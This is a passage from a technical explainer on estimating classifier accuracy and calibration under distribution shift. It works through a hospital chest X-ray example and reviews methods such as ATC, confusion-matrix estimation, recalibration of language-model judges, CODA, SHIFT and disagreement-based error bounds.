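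Garg and colleagues illustrate the result with two overlapping bell curves instead of cloudy and clear images. A sign error in their derivation leads them to state that, in this example, covariate shift and label shift imply different error rates for every classifier. The two rates are in fact equal if the classes are equally common in the source and the classifier's cut-off lies halfway between the curves. The impossibility result still holds, because it requires only one classifier for which the rates differ.

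Confidence has the same problem. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* gives the simplest example, in which all target inputs are identical and the true probability is either 0.25 or 0.75. Any probability a method reports is off by at least 0.25 for one of these two values.

### When the labels change

Concept shift, a change in how scores relate to correctness, is the clearest example of this failure. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a September 2026 audit of language models that grade answers, includes an artificial test of it. The researchers kept the distribution of the models' scores the same but reversed their meaning, so a score that had indicated an 80 percent chance of being correct now indicated a 20 percent chance. They then recalibrated the scores using source labels. The Brier score was about 0.31 whether they used no importance weights, estimated weights or exact ones, which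 is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always reporting 0.5.

As with the two definitions of pneumonia in the first section, the inputs and the model's confidence give no sign of this failure. The hospital has to ask how each institution defines its labels and who assigned them.

### Inputs with no counterpart in the source

Importance weighting leaves out target inputs that never occur in the source, such as image kind C in the earlier example. Methods based on confidence can still estimate accuracy on such inputs, but the estimate is often poor. Besides the animal pictures described earlier, Garg and colleagues tested three other collections, where each class in the test data contains either the same kinds of object as in training or new ones. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points.

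| Collection | ATC, familiar kinds | ATC, new kinds | Average confidence, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 3.9 | 10.3 | 21.6 |
| Entity-30 | 7.8 | 14.3 | 26.3 |
| Nonliving-26 | 10.2 | 20.1 | 29.9 |

ATC was much better than average confidence but still too inaccurate to be of much use on the new kinds.

If a classifier can tell source images from target images almost perfectly on images it wasn't trained on, the two sets may hardly overlap. But a harmless difference, such as a scanner's stamp, would also let the classifier separate them perfectly.

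### Confidence and class frequencies in chest X-rays

Label-free estimates can also fail when a model stays confident while it gets worse, or when a disease becomes more or less common. Both problems are particularly relevant to hospitals, and Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) tested them on chest X-rays in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*.

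A model can be right on 95 percent of patients and still miss every case of a rare disease, so their methods estimate the whole confusion matrix, which counts true and false positives and negatives. CM-ATC, the version based on ATC, sets a separate threshold for each predicted class. This approach comes from Li and colleagues' 2022 study, which used it only to estimate overall accuracy. CM-ATC uses the share of target predictions above each threshold to estimate how many of the model's positive and negative predictions are correct.

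Suppose the model calls 300 of 1,000 target images positive, and 60 percent of those predictions are above the threshold for positives. The estimate is then 180 true positives and 120 false positives. If 92 percent of the 700 negative predictions are above the threshold for negatives, the estimate is 644 true negatives and 56 false negatives. The estimated sensitivity is 180 / (180 + 56) = 0.76, and the estimated accuracy is 0.82.

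A second version, CM-DoC, applies DoC to each predicted class. The researchers compared both versions with an older method that uses the average confidence in each predicted class without adjusting it. They also tested plain ATC and DoC, replacing accuracy with the measure being estimated.

The real shifts were between three public collections of 223,228, 160,861 and 112,120 X-rays. Separate models were trained on each collection to detect fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung, and every model was tested on held-out images from all three collections. The accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.7 points on images from a model's own collection and 5 points on images from the other two.

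CM-ATC was the best method overall. Taking confidence at face value estimated specificity about as well as accuracy, but it was much worse for sensitivity and failed badly for precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. Temperature scaling brought no clear improvement.

The estimates that Flühmann and colleagues call reliable are good enough for a rough check, but an error of 5 points is almost as large as the 6-point difference between models A and B in the first section.

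The researchers added two white vertical bars to some images of the largest collection to study confident mistakes. In 80 percent of the training images, the bars followed a pattern, appearing if there was fluid around the lungs and not otherwise. The models learned to rely on the bars. The researchers then built test sets of 1,000 images in which the share following the pattern ranged from none to all, with 50 random test sets for each share.

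As exceptions to the pattern became more common, performance fell. The estimates fell too, but not far enough, because the models were still overconfident on the exceptions. When the pattern was more common than in training, the estimates were too low. So a drop in average confidence is a sign of trouble, but performance may have fallen further than confidence did.

ATC can also fail because its two kinds of error stop cancelling, as in Garg and colleagues' artificial case. Among images whose unreliable feature points to the wrong class, the strength of the reliable feature might range evenly from 0 to 10. If the model is wrong below 2 and its confidence grows with the distance from 2, ATC counts the images between 1 and 3 as wrong. It misses the confident mistakes between 0 and 1 but wrongly counts the same number of correct predictions between 2 and 3, so the errors cancel. If the strength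 only reaches 2.5 on the target data, the model is wrong on 80 percent of these images, but ATC estimates that it is wrong on 60 percent.

To test changes in class frequency, Flühmann and colleagues varied the share of patients with fluid around the lungs from 5 to 95 percent, compared with 38 percent in the original data. No method estimated all three metrics well. Plain ATC and DoC gave good estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which don't depend on how common the disease is, but poor estimates of precision, which does. The confusion-matrix methods had smaller, though still high, errors on precision and larger errors on sensitivity and specificity.

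Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.80, the share of patients with the disease falls from 38 to 10 percent, and confidence within each predicted class stays the same. CM-ATC then keeps its source estimates for the two classes.

| | True value on target | CM-ATC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.83 |

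The accuracy estimate looks fine while the other two are badly wrong. The hospital could notice that the model now classifies 26 percent of images as positive instead of 43 percent. But covariate shift can also change this share, as the cloudy X-rays showed, and it requires a different correction. The researchers recommend combining performance estimates with methods that detect and identify the shift.

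### Population change mixed with faulty data

Sometimes the patients change and the records become inaccurate at the same time. Suppose a software update makes the new hospital record all bedridden patients as standing. Model A's estimated accuracy would be 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.905, while its true accuracy would still be 0.725.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, from October 2026, examines this problem for a music streaming service that predicts which customers will cancel. If customers listen less, they are more likely to cancel. If the service loses half its listening records and fills the gaps with zeros, the data also show less listening, but nobody has become more likely to cancel.

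The researchers compared two ways of estimating the model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity. Importance weighting assumes that the customers changed. Optimal transport assumes that only the recorded values changed. It pairs current records with older labelled ones and copies the labels. The table gives each estimate's average error on the F1 scale from 0 to 1.

| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
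|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records are lost | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works only for the change it assumes. When both changes happened, assuming that the model's performance hadn't changed worked better than using these methods.

The proposed solution is to reproduce the fault in the labelled source data, for example by deleting the same share of values, and run the model on the damaged data. Importance weights based on the unaffected columns account for the change in population. For missing values, this method reduced the average error in estimated accuracy for the streaming service to 3.0 points, from 4.9 with ordinary weighting. Over twelve other prediction tasks, the error fell from 2.6 points to 1.7.

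These faults were simulated, and the method was given the right fault to reproduce. In a twelve-week trial on the streaming data, the method still missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate almost doubled. The fall occurred even without the simulated faults, and its cause is unknown.

Faulty data often leave signs in system logs, such as failed table joins or outdated files. But the size of a fault poorly predicts the damage it does. In week 6 of the trial, a failed join affected many customers, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting a changed list of payment types would have helped more.

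### Source data that leave patients out

Source labels can mislead if some patients are less likely than others to be in the data. Pfohl and colleagues analysed when this selection bias makes a model's subgroup performance unrepresentative of the population.

Suppose 20 percent of both standing and bedridden patients have pneumonia. In both groups, a model detects 60 percent of the cases and correctly classifies 95 percent of the other patients, so its accuracy is 0.88. The hospital's archive contains every standing patient. For bedridden patients, it contains all the pneumonia cases but only a quarter of the others, so half of the archived bedridden patients have pneumonia. The model's accuracy on them is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.775. In the archive, the model therefore looks 10.5 points less accurate on bedridden patients than on standing ones, although its accuracy is the same for both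 groups in the population.

The same archive can also hide a real calibration error. Suppose 100 bedridden patients have images that indicate a 20 percent chance of pneumonia, and the archive contains the 20 with pneumonia but only 20 of the others. A model that fits the archive perfectly gives these patients a probability of 0.50. The model looks well calibrated on the archive, but its estimate is 30 percentage points too high for the population.

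Whether this happens depends on what determined the selection. Pfohl and colleagues consider the best possible model that also knows each patient's group:

- If selection depends only on the inputs or only on the group, the model remains calibrated in the population.
- If it depends only on the diagnosis, the model is miscalibrated, but in the same way for every group.
- If it depends on the diagnosis together with the inputs or the group, as in the example, the miscalibration can also differ between groups.

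A larger archive collected in the same way would have the same bias. Importance weights based on the images can't remove it either, because the chance of pneumonia for a given image is different in the archive. If the hospital knows that it kept a quarter of the bedridden patients without pneumonia, it can count each of them four times. Otherwise the hospital can't detect the problem from the archive alone and has to find out how its records were collected.

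### An audit of language-model judges

Developers often use a language model to judge how likely another model's answer is to be correct. They can recalibrate the judge's probabilities on a task with known answers, but may then use the judge on a different task. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* tested how well the recalibration transfers.

The audit covered thirteen judges and eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming, summarising and general knowledge, with 40 questions each. Two small language models wrote the answers. Moving each judge from one task to another gave 1,176 transfers. For each transfer, the researchers fitted the correction on 24 source questions, tested it on 24 target questions, and kept the other 16 target questions as a separate labelled sample.

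The main results come from 448 transfers with eight small judges. Platt scaling, one of the corrections, resembles temperature scaling but can also move all the probabilities up or down. The table shows the average change in Brier score (negative is better) and the share of transfers where the correction did harm.

| Correction | Change in Brier score | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling on the source task | −0.147 | 13% |
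| Temperature scaling on all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling corrected for label shift | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling with 16 target labels | −0.171 | 9% |

The improvements look large because the judges started out so bad. Their average Brier score was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 a judge would score by always reporting 0.5. Temperature scaling on the source task lowered the average only to 0.267. Much of its benefit may come from moving extreme probabilities towards 0.5, which helps any badly overconfident judge.

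Importance weights made no difference. The researchers attribute this to how little the questions in different tasks have in common, since a classifier could typically separate source from target questions perfectly. This is plausible for mathematics and programming, but the classifier might have separated even similar questions perfectly, because it had only 40 questions and a very large number of word features, and the researchers trained and applied it on the same data.

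The effective sample size was also misleading. It was typically 23.9 out of 24, which would normally suggest that the source and target are similar. But source questions that are all equally unlike the target also get about the same weight, so the effective sample size is high even though the weights correct nothing.

### What an accuracy gap certifies

The audit's main question was whether a difference in accuracy between two tasks can predict that a correction will fail. Accuracy here is the share of correct answers, so measuring it on the target requires some labels.

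A gap in accuracy between the source and target tasks proves there is calibration error only if the judge's average probability doesn't change by the same amount. Suppose 70 percent of answers are correct on the source task and 40 percent on the target, and the corrected probabilities average 0.70 on the source. If they average 0.60 on the target, they are 20 points too high on average, so the calibration error must be at least 20 points. If they average 0.40, they match the target accuracy on average, so the 30-point gap doesn't prove any calibration error.

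The absence of a gap doesn't prove that the correction works, either. Suppose a judge reports 0.25 for half of the answers and 0.75 for the other half, and is perfectly calibrated on the source. On the target, the pattern reverses: 75% of the answers scored 0.25 are correct, and only 25% of those scored 0.75 are. Average confidence and accuracy are both still 50%, so there is no gap, even though every probability is off by 50 percentage points.

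In practice, the gap was a weak guide to the harm done by Platt scaling. The correlation between them was 0.25, with a 95 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 with answers from the second language model. If the researchers had measured the gap and the harm on the same questions, the first figure would have been 0.44, which shows that shared labels can exaggerate such a relationship.

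They also turned the gap into a formal test that allows for sampling error. The test can prove that a correction fails, but not that it works. With 16 labelled questions per task, the allowance for error totals about 2.7. The gap can't exceed 1, so the test could never detect anything. In simulations with 1,024 labels, it detected 13 percent of the harmful corrections.

### When the shift is mild

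A method can also fail to help because there is nothing to correct. Joo and Klabjan suspect this is why weighting didn't help with XLM-R and GPT-2, though they give no figures for that result. They leave open whether weighting is generally less effective when the shift is mild.

An artificial test in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* suggests that it is. Under a mild covariate shift, Platt scaling had a Brier score of 0.232 without weights, 0.231 with estimated weights and 0.234 with exact ones. The correction learned on the source already described how often each score was right, and that relation hadn't changed. In a test with a strong shift and a relation that Platt scaling couldn't represent, estimated weights reduced the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256.

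However, mildness may not fully explain the language models' results. Garg and colleagues tested weights based on confidence with DistilBERT, a smaller language model. On product reviews, average confidence was already within 2.4 points of the true accuracy, and weighting reduced the error only to 2.3. On online comments, average confidence was off by 11.0 points, and weighting still reduced the error only to 10.8.

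Results from newer language models suggest that a correction can also harm a model that is already fairly well calibrated. In the audit, four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters started with an average Brier score of 0.299, and Platt scaling fitted on another task made 55 percent of their transfers worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best uncorrected score, 0.232, and Platt scaling worsened it by 0.052 on average. But the tasks in these transfers were very different, so these results do not test Joo and Klabjan's conjecture about mild shifts.

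## Checking the estimates with a few labels

A few labels from the hospital's own X-rays can answer questions that unlabelled data can't, however much of it there is. In the earlier cloudy X-ray example, the model's accuracy was 0.90 if pneumonia had become more common and 0.74 if patients had cloudier lungs for other reasons. In the first case 90 percent of the cloudy images show pneumonia, and in the second only half do. Suppose a radiologist labels 20 randomly chosen cloudy images, and the hospital concludes that pneumonia has become more common if at least 15 of them show it. The hospital will then pick the wrong explanation at most about 2 percent of the time.

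Labels also reveal large errors in a group's estimated accuracy. If the model is right on 80 percent of a group, the accuracy measured on 100 random images has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/100}=0.04$, so the 95 percent interval is about plus or minus 8 points. With 100 labels, we can therefore detect an error of 15 or 20 points in the estimate, but not one of 3 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many labels, so an interval of plus or minus 2 points requires about 1,600 labels in that group alone.

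A hundred labels are too few to measure calibration well. Split across ten confidence groups, they leave ten per group, so each group's measured accuracy is typically off by about 10 points. Even a perfectly calibrated model would appear to have an ECE of about 10 points.

The labels must follow the hospital's own definition of pneumonia. If the radiologist uses the source data's definition, the check will miss the same concept shift that the label-free methods miss.

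### Spreading labels over groups

The simplest plan is to label each group in proportion to its size. If the hospital mainly wants the overall accuracy, it can do slightly better by also considering how uncertain each group is. With $n_G$ random labels in group $G$, the variance of the estimated overall accuracy is

$$\sum_G P_T(G)^2\,\frac{\alpha_T(G)\bigl(1-\alpha_T(G)\bigr)}{n_G}$$

For a fixed total number of labels, this is smallest when $n_G$ is proportional to $P_T(G)\sqrt{\alpha_T(G)(1-\alpha_T(G))}$. Groups where the model is right about half the time therefore get more labels than equally common groups where it is nearly always right. The true accuracies are unknown, but we can use the label-free estimates in their place.

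A hospital that considers errors in one group more serious can also multiply that group's share of the labels by how many times more serious they are. The table shows three ways to spread 300 labels for model A, whose target accuracies are 0.95 for standing patients, 0.80 for sitting patients and 0.50 for those in bed. The margins are two standard errors, in percentage points.

| Labels spread by | Standing | Sitting | Lying in bed | Margin, overall | Margin, lying in bed |
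|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 90 | 90 | 120 | 4.7 | 9.1 |
| Size and uncertainty | 51 | 93 | 156 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| Size, uncertainty and triple cost for patients in bed | 25 | 46 | 229 | 5.1 | 6.6 |

The overall margin hardly changes, so the hospital can take more of its labels from the group it worries about. But it then has to weight each group's result by that group's share of the patients. Without the weighting, the 300 labels in the last row would give an accuracy of about 0.58, when the true figure is 0.725.

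The hospital can also adjust the plan as labels come in. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (Zhu, Wu and Xu, 2026) describes a method of this kind that Ji and colleagues published in 2021. It groups inputs by predicted class and confidence, and uses the model's own outputs as a first guess at each group's accuracy. Suppose the first guess for a group is 0.80 and counts as much as 10 labels, 8 right and 2 wrong. If the model then gets 10 of 20 labelled images in that group right, the estimate becomes (8 + 10) / (10 + 20) = 0.60. The method uses Thompson sampling to choose which group to label from next. To find the weakest group, it draws a plausible accuracy at random for every group and selects an image to label from the group with the lowest draw.

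Active testing goes further and picks the individual inputs that seem most informative. This reduces random error but can introduce bias. Zhu and colleagues tried it on a text classifier with a true accuracy of 69.5 percent. The typical error of the estimates stayed near 3.5 points from 10 labels to 100, but from about 60 labels on, the estimates were too high on average. The growing bias offset the drop in random error. Picking images at random within each group avoids this bias.

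### Labels for choosing a model

Small differences between models are very expensive to confirm. Joo and Klabjan's method led the best target-only criterion by about 0.1 points. Suppose two models differ by that much, and on 5 percent of inputs one is right and the other wrong. After $n$ labels, the measured gap has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.05/n}$. For the gap to equal two standard errors,

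$$n=\frac{4\times0.05}{0.001^2}=200{,}000$$

Even then, the measured gap would fall short of two standard errors about half of the time. Raising the chance of reaching two standard errors to 80 percent takes roughly twice as many labels. Models A and B differ by 5.9 points. If they disagree on 15 percent of the X-rays, about 170 labels would make the expected gap two standard errors.

The radiologist only needs to label the images on which the two models disagree, about 25 of the 170, because an image on which they agree can't change which one is more accurate. If the hospital only wants to know which model is better on a fixed set of 4,000 images, and the models disagree on 5 percent of them, labelling those 200 is enough to determine this exactly, though not for future patients.

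This shortcut does not work if the hospital also cares whether a model is less confident in the predictions it gets wrong. Suppose both models predict "no pneumonia" for two X-rays, but each is more confident about a different one. If one of the patients has pneumonia, the better model is the one that was less confident about that patient. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, studied this using a score that penalises errors more when the model is more confident about them. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, labels on the disagreements settled every choice by accuracy but none by this score. Identifying the better model by this score with certainty took at least 56 to 57 percent of all labels on average, even when the labels were chosen with hindsight. A hospital that accepts some risk of error would need fewer, but it should not expect 25 labels to show which model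 is better at flagging doubtful X-rays.

### Consensus-driven active model selection

With many candidates, it is less obvious which disagreements to label. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) introduced a method called CODA for this:

1. Add up all the candidates' probabilities for each image and take the class with the highest total as a provisional label.
2. Compare each candidate with the provisional labels. This gives a first guess at its confusion matrix.
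3. Calculate each candidate's probability of being the most accurate.
4. Find the image whose label should most reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is best, and have an expert label it.
5. Update the confusion matrices and go back to step 3.

The confusion matrices let CODA use one label to update its estimates for more than one image. If a candidate misses a pneumonia case, CODA lowers its estimate of that candidate's accuracy on all pneumonia cases.

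The researchers tested CODA on 26 tasks with over 3,500 models in total. It found a model within 1 point of the best with fewer than 25 labels in more than half of the tasks, and with fewer than 100 in more than 80 percent. It needed over 70 percent fewer labels to find the best model than the best earlier method. On 18 of the tasks, CODA had the smallest loss, meaning the accuracy a user would lose by relying on its current choice while the labels come in. The table gives this loss for four tasks, in percentage points, averaged over the first 100 labels.

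| Task | Random labelling | Best other method | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, from paintings to photographs | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0.02 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Toxic online comments | 1.4 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Grammatical sentences (CoLA) | 3.7 | 1.7 | 22.3 |

The last three tasks have two classes, like the hospital's, and CODA did worse than random labelling on all three. On CoLA, the chosen model was 0.4 points below the best after 50 labels but 56 points below after 100, because CODA had switched to a model that gives every sentence the same answer. The researchers attribute the failures on CoLA and the toxic comments to unequal classes combined with strongly biased models. CODA overestimated how common the rare class was. It did well on several other two-class tasks, so having two classes doesn't by itself explain the failures.

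A hospital where pneumonia is rare could have the same problem. It can reduce this risk by discarding candidate models that nearly always predict one class, and by checking the model CODA selects on a separate random sample. It needs that sample anyway to estimate accuracy, because CODA picks images to label on which the candidates disagree, and these are usually harder than average.

### Testing whether a subgroup has got worse

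So far the hospital has chosen the groups itself. Singh and colleagues also search for affected subgroups, with a framework called SHIFT, which produced the findings on readmissions and health insurance in the first section. The user sets the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop in performance that matter, for example 5 percent of patients and 2 points of accuracy.

SHIFT splits a subgroup's rise in error into two parts. Let $Z_S(x)$ and $Z_T(x)$ be the model's error rates on input $x$ in the source and target settings. For a subgroup $A$, the rise is

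$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T[Z_S\mid A]-\mathbb{E}_S[Z_S\mid A]}_{\text{changed inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T[Z_T-Z_S\mid A]}_{\text{changed outcomes}}$$

In the first section's example, a larger share of blurred images raised model A's error on sitting patients from 20 to 25 percent. Blurred images now make up three quarters of that group. If a different definition of pneumonia also raises the error on those images from 30 to 38 percent, the group's error rises to 31 percent. Of the 11-point increase, 5 points come from changed inputs and 6 from changed outcomes.

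For each part, SHIFT uses half of the data to find the subgroup that seems worst affected, and the other half to test whether the drop there is real. Without this split, the search would nearly always find a subgroup that looked bad by chance. If the test finds a drop, SHIFT then tests whether a change in only a few variables could explain it. It reports a variable as a possible cause unless the data rule it out, so the list of possible causes is longer when there is little data.

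Knowing which subgroup is affected can help repair the model. In the insurance example, retraining the model for everybody on 2,000 labelled people from Louisiana raised its AUC from 69.2 to 73.0 percent. Updating it only for the affected subgroup, using only the demographic variables that SHIFT had flagged, raised the AUC to 74.8 percent. One subgroup had an AUC of 41.8 percent after retraining for everybody and 66.4 percent after the targeted update, although both figures are very uncertain.

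SHIFT loses power quickly as subgroups get smaller. In a simulation with 2,000 people per setting, Singh and colleagues changed the outcomes for 7.8 percent of them. SHIFT detected the change in 56 percent of runs, while two standard tests for any change in the data detected it in 26 and 6 percent. The researchers advise looking only for subgroups with at least 100 data points. A hospital with 500 labelled X-rays could therefore look only for subgroups that make up at least a fifth of its patients. This makes SHIFT better suited to outcomes that hospitals record anyway, such as readmissions, than to diagnoses that a radiologist has to supply one by one.

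### Bounds from disagreement

Sometimes the hospital only needs to know that accuracy meets some minimum. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) gives a pessimistic bound on accuracy that needs no target labels. The method trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source images and disagree with it as often as possible on target images. It assumes that the model's real drop in accuracy is no larger than the drop it would have if the critic's answers were correct.

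Let $\epsilon_S$ be the model's measured error on the source data, and let $d_S$ and $d_T$ be the shares of source and target images on which the critic disagrees with it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the target error is then at most

$$\epsilon_S+(d_T-d_S)+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}}$$

where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of source and target images. Suppose the source error is 10 percent and the critic disagrees with the model on 4 percent of source images and 24 percent of target images. The first two terms give 30 percent. With 10,000 images of each kind and $\delta=0.01$, the last term adds 3 points, so the model's accuracy should be at least 0.67. With 100 images of each kind it would add 34 points, which makes the bound useless for small groups.

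The critic is a deliberately simple linear classifier that uses either the model's internal features or only its raw scores. The paper argues that even a simple critic should be more pessimistic than reality, because the critic is chosen to make the model fail and the true labels are not. It tests this on eleven image collections. The table shows how often the true accuracy was at least as high as predicted and the average error of the prediction in percentage points, with separate results for models trained with DANN or CDAN.

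| Method | Held, other models | Held, DANN and CDAN | Error, other models | Error, DANN and CDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 29% | 13% | 6.7 | 8.5 |
| DoC | 17% | 2% | 10.6 | 10.8 |
| Bound from features | 100% | 100% | 28.1 | 19.2 |
| Bound from raw scores | 99% | 75% | 14.9 | 9.5 |

ATC and DoC are point estimates, so we shouldn't expect them to hold every time. An estimate that is too high as often as too low would hold about half of the time, but ATC held in only 29 percent of cases. The bounds hold far more often because they are much more pessimistic.

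DANN and CDAN train a model's features to look alike on source and target images. This makes it harder for the critic to agree with the model on source images while disagreeing on target images, so the bound can be too optimistic. Rosenfeld and Garg expected this failure before testing. They also assume that the same labelling rule applies to source and target images, so a hospital that defines pneumonia differently can't rely on the bound.

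### An order of work

A sensible first step is to estimate each group's accuracy with two methods that depend on different assumptions, such as ATC, which relies on the model's confidence, and Mandoline, which relies on what people know about the shift. Comparing several confidence measures, as Li and colleagues advise, is not enough, because their measures all come from the same raw scores, and a confidently wrong model could make them all misleading.

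Next, the hospital compares the estimates group by group, because errors can cancel in the overall average. It spends most of its labels where the two methods disagree. It should keep some for the other groups too, since both methods can be wrong in the same direction. Here is an invented result for model A:

| Patients | ATC | Mandoline | Labels | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.94 | 0.95 | 25 | 24 |
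| Sitting | 0.79 | 0.78 | 25 | 20 |
| Lying in bed | 0.72 | 0.52 | 100 | 51 |

The hospital should decide beforehand how large an error it can tolerate, say 10 points. It should accept an estimate only if the whole interval from the labels lies within that tolerance, because with very few labels the interval is so wide that almost any estimate would fall inside it. Zhu and colleagues test whether an estimation method's average error over repeated runs lies within a set tolerance, and the same idea works for a single estimate. For patients in bed, the 90 percent interval from the labels runs from 0.43 to 0.59. All of it lies within 10 points of Mandoline's 0.52, so the hospital can accept that estimate and drop ATC's for this group. The 25 labels in each of the other groups can rule out only large errors; for sitting patients, the margin is still 16 points.

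If 62 of the 100 predictions had been correct, neither estimate would pass. The hospital should correct the group's estimate, most simply by using the measured 0.62 as both the group's accuracy and its confidence. If only 38 had been correct, both estimates would be clearly too high, and the hospital should reject them. It should also check whether its definition of pneumonia differs from the source data's, and label more X-rays of standing and sitting patients before trusting the estimates for them.
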